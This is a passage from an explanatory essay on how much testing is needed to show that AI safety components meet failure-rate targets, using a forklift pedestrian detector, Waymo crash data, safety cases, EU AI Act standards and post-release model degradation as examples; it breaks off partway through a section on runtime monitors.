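n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

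p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. It doesn't mean that this particular device has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The forklift target is 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, so the maker needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 50 trucks have 10,000 encounters a year between them, so this would take the whole fleet three years. If one miss occurs, the maker has to rule out every rate at which a result of "one miss or none" would be reasonably likely. The condition becomes

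e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05

which gives np ≈ 4.74 and a test of about 47,000 encounters.

| Misses allowed in the test (illustration) | Encounters needed | Years of fleet operation | Chance that a device missing 1 in 50,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4.7 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 | 87% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 7.8 | 93% |

The last column shows that a device five times better than the target has only slightly more than an even chance of passing the shortest test, and that a device that only just meets the target fails it 95% of the time. The maker therefore needs either a device much better than the target requires or a longer test.

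It also has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for no misses, gets one, and then extends the test to 47,000 encounters, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the probability of approving a device right at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### When 30,000 encounters count for less

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent. If the maker stages 300 scenes and records each one 100 times, it has 30,000 recordings but perhaps only 300 independent tests. In the worst case, the device responds the same way to every recording of a scene, and the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100, a rate at which it could miss 100 people a year.

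The trials also have to resemble use. In the illustration, people are kneeling in 2% of encounters, so 30,000 encounters from ordinary operation would include about 600 with a kneeling person. If the device misses none of them, the maker has shown only that it misses fewer than 1 kneeling person in 200. The component target, however, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for every posture. Showing that the device meets this limit for kneeling people would take 1.5 million encounters, or 150 years of ordinary operation.

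The third assumption is that the system stays the same. If the maker updates the model twice a year, each version has only about 5,000 encounters, too few to support a claimed miss rate below roughly 1 in 1,700. Combining the encounters from different versions is fair only if there is good reason to think that updates never make the device worse, and retraining with a different random seed can make it worse.

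Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody has seen yet, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to that work, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. If the device misses someone but the forklift driver brakes in time, there may be no record of the miss. If the log captures only half of all misses, a log showing none over 30,000 encounters supports a limit of 1 in 5,000.

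Three years of operation also normally come after release, so the evidence arrives too late to inform the decision to release. The maker could fit the devices to working trucks without connecting them to the brakes, leave the drivers in charge, and compare the footage with what the devices detected. The pickers would then not have to rely on an unproven brake, but someone would have to search the footage for people the devices missed.

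### 271 million miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

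That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

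The distance now looks much more achievable. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 and 3.77. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

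Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses the average death rate for all American roads.

Independent researchers also found a benefit. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Choosing which crashes to keep took judgement. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because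 other companies don't publish their mileage.

The assumptions behind the forklift test cause problems here too. Waymo pools miles from many software releases and acknowledges that separating them by release would weaken the statistics. The total therefore shows how the service has performed over several years, but it is weaker evidence about the current release. The conditions are also limited, because the comparison leaves out motorways and the cities it covers get little snow.

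*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This complicates the injury figures, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes setting off an airbag in its own vehicles are 95% rarer than the human benchmark. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in injuries between Waymo and human drivers.

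But nearly all of this evidence came after Waymo had started carrying passengers. The company treats it as a check on decisions already made. It relies on other methods and a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

### What earlier evidence adds

A tester rarely starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its accident-free miles, and prefers to ask how much those miles add to people's existing confidence, since nobody would put a car on the road without many earlier precautions.

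In the forklift illustration, suppose reviews and laboratory tests leave a 90% chance that the device is good and misses 1 person in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad and misses 1 in 1,000. The fleet has 3,000 encounters in less than four months. If the device misses no one in those encounters, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.6%. If the earlier evidence had left a 50% chance that the device was bad, that chance would still be about 5% after the same encounters.

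This is much faster than three years, but only because the example allows just two kinds of device. A device that misses 1 person in 5,000, twice the permitted rate, would get through those 3,000 encounters without a miss 55% of the time. A short trial is therefore good at exposing very bad devices but poor at telling slightly unacceptable ones from acceptable ones. The researcher on the mailing list warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

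Some systems have to meet far stricter targets. Sifakis puts the failure rate required of safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and argues that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure. If each of the 50 forklifts works 2,000 hours a year, the fleet works 100,000 hours a year and would need 3,000 years. The forklift target of one miss a year across the fleet, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, is a thousand times less strict but still takes years to demonstrate.

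Testing alone couldn't establish 10⁻⁸ for a conventional component either. As Sifakis notes, engineers establish it by combining tests with formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), fault tolerance and knowledge of the system's operating limits. They have less to combine for a learned component, because they can't fully verify it formally.

### Making up for missing trials

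Kalra and Paddock's RAND report suggested supplementing road testing with methods including simulators, scenario tests, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec's coverage when it was published. Each method can replace some of the missing trials but requires a new assumption.

Simulation is the cheapest way to test the device. A computer could generate 30,000 forklift encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But the results apply to simulated images, and a simulated picker may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one. The maker can check this by staging some of the simulated scenes in a real warehouse. If the device reacts differently in the two versions, the 30,000 results are weak evidence of how it will react in a real warehouse.

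Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but a collection of crashes by human drivers can't include accidents that only software would cause, such as the one in which a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

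Staged tests help with rare conditions. A team that staged one encounter with a kneeling person every minute could collect 30,000 in 500 hours, whereas waiting for them to happen would take 150 years. The team would have to keep changing the people, clothes, aisles, pallets and lighting to avoid repeating the same scene.

Proof works for the parts that people can specify exactly. In the forklift, a short conventional program turns a detection into a brake command. Engineers could prove that, for every possible input, the program sends the command within a set time whenever the detector reports a person. No number of tests could show this. The detector has no exact specification, so they couldn't prove that it reports every person. Researchers can sometimes prove that a network's output for a particular image won't change when the pixels change slightly, but such a proof doesn't cover an image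 of someone in a posture absent from the network's training data.

Redundancy seems to be the most effective way to reduce testing. Suppose the maker adds a laser scanner, and the truck brakes if either the camera or the scanner detects a person. If each misses 1 person in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person in 1 encounter in 10,000. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a miss are enough to show a miss rate of at most 1 in 100, so the maker might hope to test each sensor on 300 encounters instead of testing the combined system on 30,000.

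As with the four images of one person, the saving depends on the failures being independent. If a stack of pallets hides someone from both sensors in 1 encounter in 1,000, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 900, eleven times the target. The maker would again need 30,000 encounters to show by testing that such shared failures happen in fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000. A second sensor makes the truck safer and usually belongs in the design, but it doesn't shorten the proof much unless the maker can show in another way that the two sensors fail for different reasons.

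### The forklift's safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into one argument for a claim about the whole system. Waymo says its safety case is meant to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the evidence before its cars drive without a human driver.

The stated conditions matter as much as the claim. In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) propose building the whole argument around the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and restricting use where there isn't enough evidence. For the forklift, the top claim might be that in warehouses that meet the stated conditions, people the device fails to detect suffer no more than 0.1 serious injuries a year.

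| Supporting claim (illustration) | Evidence | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One miss in ten causes a serious injury, and the fleet has 10,000 encounters a year | Encounter counts and accident records | Drivers may grow less attentive |
| The device misses no more than 1 encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 varied recordings run on the production chip, with no misses | Some recordings may be near copies of others |
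| The recordings resemble encounters in use | Comparison with a month of footage from each warehouse | Rare situations may be absent from both |
| The truck stops within 4 m once the device detects someone | Timed brake tests at 3 m/s on floors that allow braking of 1.5 m/s² | Pads and tyres wear |
| The stated conditions hold | Lens check each shift, temperature limit, a named owner for the floor | Nobody may notice a wet patch |

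In the argument, the first three rows together give the limit of 0.1 serious injuries a year, and the last two are included because detecting a person helps only if the truck then stops.

The weakest claim is that the recordings resemble real use. Suppose the recordings include no people in reflective rain capes, or some other group that makes up 1% of real encounters, and the device misses half of that group. It would miss 50 people a year and seriously injure five, even if it handled everyone else perfectly. A perfect result on the 30,000 recordings would not reveal this. More recordings from the same warehouses would help only slightly, so the maker should instead pay for recordings from warehouses that its developers have never visited.

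### Do safety cases find danger or hide it?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write a safety case have to argue that the system is safe, usually with a release date approaching, so they will probably look harder for recordings that the device handles well than for recordings with a rain cape in them.

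Critics also object that a tidy structure can hide what is missing. A diagram with evidence beneath every claim looks complete even if it omits a hazard that nobody thought of. Readers may also count the diagram's boxes and forget to ask whether the evidence in them is good.

Both problems have contributed to deaths. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

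Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that were easier to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risk. Other defenders propose having a separate team attack the argument, and listing the doubts about each claim beside the evidence, as the last column of the forklift table does. They can also point out that a checklist doesn't cover unforeseen hazards either, and gives an outsider less reasoning to examine. If the SMIRK team hadn't published both its written requirement and its results, readers couldn't see that the results used a looser limit.

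The defenders are right that a written argument is better than an unwritten one. But their remedies work only if someone without a stake in the release reads the case and has the power to reject it.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it reaches the market. Often the provider does this check itself. Stettinger and colleagues describe the arrangement in the draft Act, which the final law kept in outline. Products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, go through the outside checks required by that law. For most other high-risk systems, including recruitment software, providers assess their own product. The draft required a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to carry out assessments, only for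 biometric identification.

National authorities can step in later, when people are already using a system. They can examine the source code and order the company to withdraw the system, even if it complies with the Act but still poses a risk.

Providers can make their position much stronger by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can rebut this presumption, but the European Commission explains that the burden of proof shifts to them, so they have to show that the system does not comply.

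Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for the 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

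The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October. The others, including the risk-management draft prEN 18228, were still unfinished a week later.

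In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent. The request matters because the experts who draft a standard in effect decide what evidence an authority will accept by default.

### Certifying a process and certifying behaviour

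EN 18286 deals with how a company organises its work, so following it is at best indirect evidence of how a product behaves. An auditor could confirm that the forklift maker sets its pass marks before testing, keeps records of every version and investigates complaints. The maker could do all this and still release a device that misses 1 kneeling person in 100, because it used recordings with too few kneeling people. The presumption from EN 18286 covers only quality management, so the maker of a high-risk system would still have to show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

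The Commission says that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems that many companies may hope to rely on, don't match the quality management that the Act requires.

Certifying behaviour has the opposite weakness. A clean test of 30,000 encounters is direct evidence about one version of the forklift's device in similar conditions. It is no evidence that the maker will test the next version as carefully, whereas an audit of the maker's procedures gives some evidence about that. An audit also takes days or weeks instead of years, which probably explains much of its appeal.

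A warehouse manager who receives only a quality-management certificate should therefore ask how many encounters the maker tested, where it recorded them, how many people the device missed, and whether the tested version is the one now on the trucks.

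## How a system stops meeting its goals after release

Suppose the device in the forklift illustration passes its test of 30,000 encounters and goes on sale. Five things can then change: the inputs, the relation between the inputs and the right response, the hardware, the way people use the product, and the software when the maker updates it. The first four can change without anyone altering the product on purpose.

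### More people crouching

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on. A change in the proportions of familiar kinds of data can be enough to cause it.

In the forklift illustration, suppose the warehouse keeps most of its stock at waist height, so people crouch in only 0.5% of encounters, less often than in the earlier examples. The device misses 1 in 20,000 standing people and 1 in 100 crouching people. Its overall miss rate is

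0.995 × 1/20,000 + 0.005 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 10,000

which just meets the target. The manager then installs racks with extra shelves near the floor, and the crouching share rises to 5%. The miss rate becomes

0.95 × 1/20,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 5.5 in 10,000

| Crouching share (illustration) | Standing people missed a year | Crouching people missed a year | Serious injuries a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
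| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.55 |

The device has not changed, so an engineer who repeated the acceptance test would get the same result. Injury records would reveal the problem slowly, since there is a 58% chance that the first year passes without a serious injury. Camera footage would reveal it within weeks if someone knew that posture matters and counted the people crouching, because their number would rise from about 4 to about 42 a month.

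The overall rate was acceptable only because the old shelves kept people upright, so the shelf layout was a domain assumption that nobody had written down.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

Conditions can also change in many places at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as requests built up, cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

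San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that, in one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars became inoperable.

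The designers had foreseen dark traffic lights, but many cars met them at the same time and needed the same remote workers. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. With a larger fleet and a larger power cut, the checks helped cause gridlock.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and if so, testing the cars one at a time could not have exposed the problem. Waymo's crash rates would not reveal it either, because they don't count cars that block an ambulance without crashing.

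Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut so that cars at dark junctions don't need to request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check, so the cars have to make good enough decisions at those junctions on their own.

Other conditions have since caused trouble. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

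### The same image, a different response

Sometimes the inputs look the same but the right response to them changes, which engineers call concept drift. In the forklift illustration, suppose the training images come from warehouses where people walk behind a yellow line and trucks stay on the other side. The model learns to ignore anyone behind the line. The manager then lets trucks cross the line to reach a new loading bay. The camera records the same people in the same places, but now the truck has to brake for some of them.

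To detect this change, someone would have to compare the device's decisions with the right ones. Comparing new images with old ones would not reveal it, because the images are alike. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives medical examples of both problems. New laboratory instruments can shift the test results that a model receives as inputs. New treatment guidelines can change how those results relate to what happens to the patient.

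### A slower chip

Hardware can fail to meet a goal while the model works perfectly. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the chip in the forklift illustration slows down to protect itself, and its response time rises from 0.3 s to 0.8 s. By the earlier formula, the stopping distance grows from 3.15 m to

3 × 0.8 + 2.25 = 4.65 m

A person 4 m ahead is now too close. The truck hits them at about 1.6 m/s, just over half its original speed.

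The device still recognises the person, so more training images would not help. A log of its detections would look normal unless it also recorded the time of each brake command. The fault disappears when the chip cools, so a technician who tests the truck the next morning may find nothing wrong. If the chip is this hot in 1% of encounters, 100 brake commands a year arrive too late, but the target allows one miss.

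Dust on the lens or a knock to the camera mount would instead alter the images the model receives. The hardware that causes such a change may not be part of the product. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which draws on interviews, includes a laboratory's switch to different hardware among the changes that can make a model's predictions fail.

### Drivers who stop watching

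People adjust to a system that works. In the forklift example, suppose the maker settled for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which is acceptable only while the drivers keep watching the aisle.

After the device has braked reliably for a year, the drivers leave the braking to it, and one miss in ten causes a serious injury instead of one in 100. The expected number of serious injuries rises from 0.1 to one a year, ten times the tolerance. The device is as accurate as before, so its records would show no change. The drivers' behaviour is fairly reasonable, since the device has braked correctly almost every time they have seen it tested.

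People's responses to a system can also make its accuracy harder to measure. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, points out that a hospital warning may prompt earlier treatment and so change the outcome that auditors later use to judge the warning. If the treatment works, a correct warning can be mistaken for a false alarm.

### How quickly models get worse

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how models age when their data doesn't change abruptly. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, each covering several years. For each dataset, they simulated many releases of four standard types of model. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, let a random amount of time pass, and divided its error on new data by its error at the start. Models got worse with age in 91%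 of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type.

Some models got worse gradually, while others performed well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed low but the gap between better and worse results widened, which an average would not show.

Other models stayed accurate for years, even when the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model remained accurate. Visible drift in the data was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would fail.

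Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. This conclusion seems too strong. A fixed model that gives the same output for the same input can only become less accurate if the inputs or their relation to the outcome have changed, perhaps too subtly to notice on a chart. The 91% figure also does not measure how much worse the models became, and models that predict share prices are very different from a camera that detects people.

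A neural network trained on three months of weather data had stronger seasonal swings in its errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. This suggests that the forklift maker should record throughout the year, because a system trained only on summer recordings may handle low winter sun poorly.

More recently, Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models, their alert thresholds or their intended use during that time.

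The study's two main measures were AUC and calibration. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

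| System | AUC before release | AUC from month 6 | Slope before release | Slope from month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcomes, predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually declined first. In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope dropped to 0.86. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have noticed little change, even though staff use the predicted risks to decide when to act.

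The decline was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. For example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the models made their predictions. This is only a correlation, and four systems in one organisation can't establish a general rate of decline. The diagnostic system's ability to rank patients fell so little that the change could be due to chance. The study shows that an unchanged model can get worse because of the equipment and routines that supply its data, though it has no direct evidence about hot chips or dusty lenses.

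### A poor model and its better successor

The well-known failure of the first Epic Sepsis Model had little to do with ageing. Epic Systems, an American health software company, sold the model to hundreds of hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

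Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Hospitals needed it to find the patients doctors had missed, so its design goal was wrong from the start, as it was for the kneeling worker in the forklift illustration.

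Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site and on every measure, so an update can improve a system.

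The study can't show whether the improvement lasts, because the researchers collected their data right after each hospital system installed the new version. They also warn that its alerts may have led clinicians to order tests and antibiotics at different times, which could make the model look more accurate. The overall rate of sepsis stayed about the same, so this effect was probably limited.

Results still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one hospital may work badly elsewhere. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model instead of the improved one.

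### Trustworthiness as a function of time

If a system can get worse and then improve, it makes little sense to call it trustworthy once and for all. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, instead treats trustworthiness as a function of time, τ(t). Designers first state the commitments that a system must keep. The function then gives the level at which the system keeps them at time t. In a simple example where the only commitment is to stay above 90% accuracy:

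- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at time t is at least 90%
- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%
- τ(t) = 0 if accuracy is below 70%

The graph of this function is flat except for drops when accuracy falls below a boundary and jumps when retraining restores it. Two copies of the same product can also diverge. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy the same tool for finding fractures in X-rays. One retrains it often on carefully chosen data, while the other retrains it rarely and with poor checks. After a while, only the first hospital's tool is still trustworthy.

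In the forklift example, let τ be 1 if the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, 0.5 if it is higher but at most 1 in 1,000, and 0 above that. The low shelves reduce τ from 1 to 0.5 as soon as people start using them. For an identical device in a warehouse with the old shelves, τ stays at 1, so trustworthiness in this sense depends on where a device is used as well as on the device itself.

The narrow reading of "during the design phase" requires τ = 1 only at release, while the broader one requires τ to stay at 1 for as long as people rely on the system.

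The approach requires someone to choose the boundaries between levels, and a warehouse manager can't tell from a level of 0.5 whether to park the trucks. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth curve because small changes in accuracy then usually don't change the level. But when accuracy hovers around 90%, a tiny change can move the level from 1 to 0.5 and back.

Measuring τ is a bigger problem, because the forklift fleet needs three years of encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure this week's τ directly. The function is most useful for systems that make many decisions and soon learn which were right. For rare failures, people have to infer its value from things they can observe sooner, such as chip temperature or the number of people crouching.

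### What did the update change?

Retraining can restore a system's accuracy but make its behaviour harder to predict. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem "update opacity", a term Hatherley introduced in 2025. Update opacity occurs when even expert users can't tell why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

Their example is a hypothetical system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Its average performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often.

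The doctors had learned from experience when to rely on the old version, and some of that knowledge is now wrong. Suppose a doctor who doesn't know about the change follows the system's advice to wait, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

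The same thing could happen in the forklift illustration. After the new shelves arrive, the maker retrains the model on more pictures of crouching people. The model now misses 1 in 1,000 of them instead of 1 in 100, and the overall miss rate falls from 5.5 to about 1.5 in 10,000. But the miss rate for people standing in full view of a truck doubles to 1 in 10,000. They could not learn this from experience, because the fleet still misses only about one standing person a year.

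Users may lack this information because nobody recorded what changed, because the record is buried in technical documents, or because they have no time to read it. Telling them about every update would hide important changes among trivial ones. Stopping updates would leave the forklifts failing to detect 1 crouching person in 100.

Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose telling users about an update when the system's measurements have moved far enough from their values at release, even if the system still meets its requirements. For the forklift, those measurements would have to include the miss rate for each posture, because the overall rate would show only an improvement.

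## Writing requirements that cover change in use

In the forklift illustration, nobody will notice the effect of the new shelves unless someone decided before release to count crouching people. A document written in the design phase can govern runtime if it contains such decisions. The maker already has a list of assumptions, each with an owner. To each assumption, it now adds what to measure, the value that triggers a response, the response, and who or what carries it out.

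### Three assumptions to watch

| Assumption (illustration) | Measurement | Threshold | Response | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The floor allows braking of at least 1.5 m/s² | Braking in a test stop at the start of each shift and in every later hard stop | Below 1.6 m/s² | The truck keeps to 2 m/s; staff dry or close the area | The truck at once, then the warehouse manager |
| The chip is cool enough to respond within 0.3 s | Chip temperature and the timing of every brake command | Within 5 °C of the point where the chip slows down, or any response over 0.3 s | The truck keeps to 2 m/s; a mechanic checks the cooling | The truck at once, then the maintenance contractor |
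| People crouch in about 0.5% of encounters | Posture in each week's encounters, about 200, which a person labels from continuous footage | 5 or more people crouching | Trucks stay out of an aisle while pickers work there; the maker retrains and retests the model | The warehouse manager, then the maker |

At 2 m/s, the truck has to stop within the 4 m available even when both faults occur together. With a response time of 0.8 s and a floor that allows braking at only 1 m/s², it stops in 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 m. A limit of 2.4 m/s would be enough for the slow chip on a floor that meets the assumption, but on the slippery floor the truck would need 4.8 m to stop.

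Slowing the trucks doesn't help the model recognise crouching people, so the last row needs a different response, and a person has to order it. The first row has a weakness too, because a test stop by the charging station can't detect a puddle at the far end of the building. If a truck first detects that puddle during a hard stop, it may be too late.

A missing reading should count as a failed check. Otherwise a broken thermometer would look the same as a cool chip.

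### Why misses come too late as a warning

Although the maker cares about misses, they are rare even when the device is far too dangerous, so counting the people it misses is an unreliable way to check its safety.

| Evidence (illustration) | Old shelves | New shelves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses expected in a month of 830 encounters | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Chance of a month without a miss | 92% | 63% |
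| Crouching people expected in a week of 200 encounters | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that 5 or more people crouch in that week | 0.4% | 97% |

A month without a miss is the most likely result in both warehouses, so nobody could tell them apart after one month. Counting misses for a year and raising the alarm at three would work better. The alarm would be raised 91% of the time in the warehouse with the new shelves and 8% of the time in the other. By the end of the year, though, the new shelves would have caused about 0.55 serious injuries on average. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every miss.

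The crouching count gives a result in a week, and a threshold of five raises a false alarm only about once in five years. The count can do this because it measures a cause of misses that is much more common than the misses themselves.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence classifications. The crouching count is a leading indicator.

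Such counts can be used to update the estimated failure rate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating conditions into situations and keeps two estimates for each: how often it occurs and how often the component fails in it. Multiplying the two estimates for each situation and adding the results gives the overall rate, as in the forklift example with standing and crouching people. If a dangerous situation becomes more common, the estimated rate rises even if no one has been hurt.

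The researchers tried this on a detector trained on driving photographs. It found 65% of people overall and 65% on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few people, the true figure for fog could be from about 8% to 45%, still far below the overall 65%. The method depends on labelling situations correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog group, the detector's performance in fog looked better than it was.

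### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A count works only if someone has thought of the thing to count. Other monitors try to flag any input that the model may handle badly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three kinds in a system that finds runways in images taken during landing:

- A monitor of operating conditions applies fixed rules to sensor readings, such as the aircraft's position and angle.
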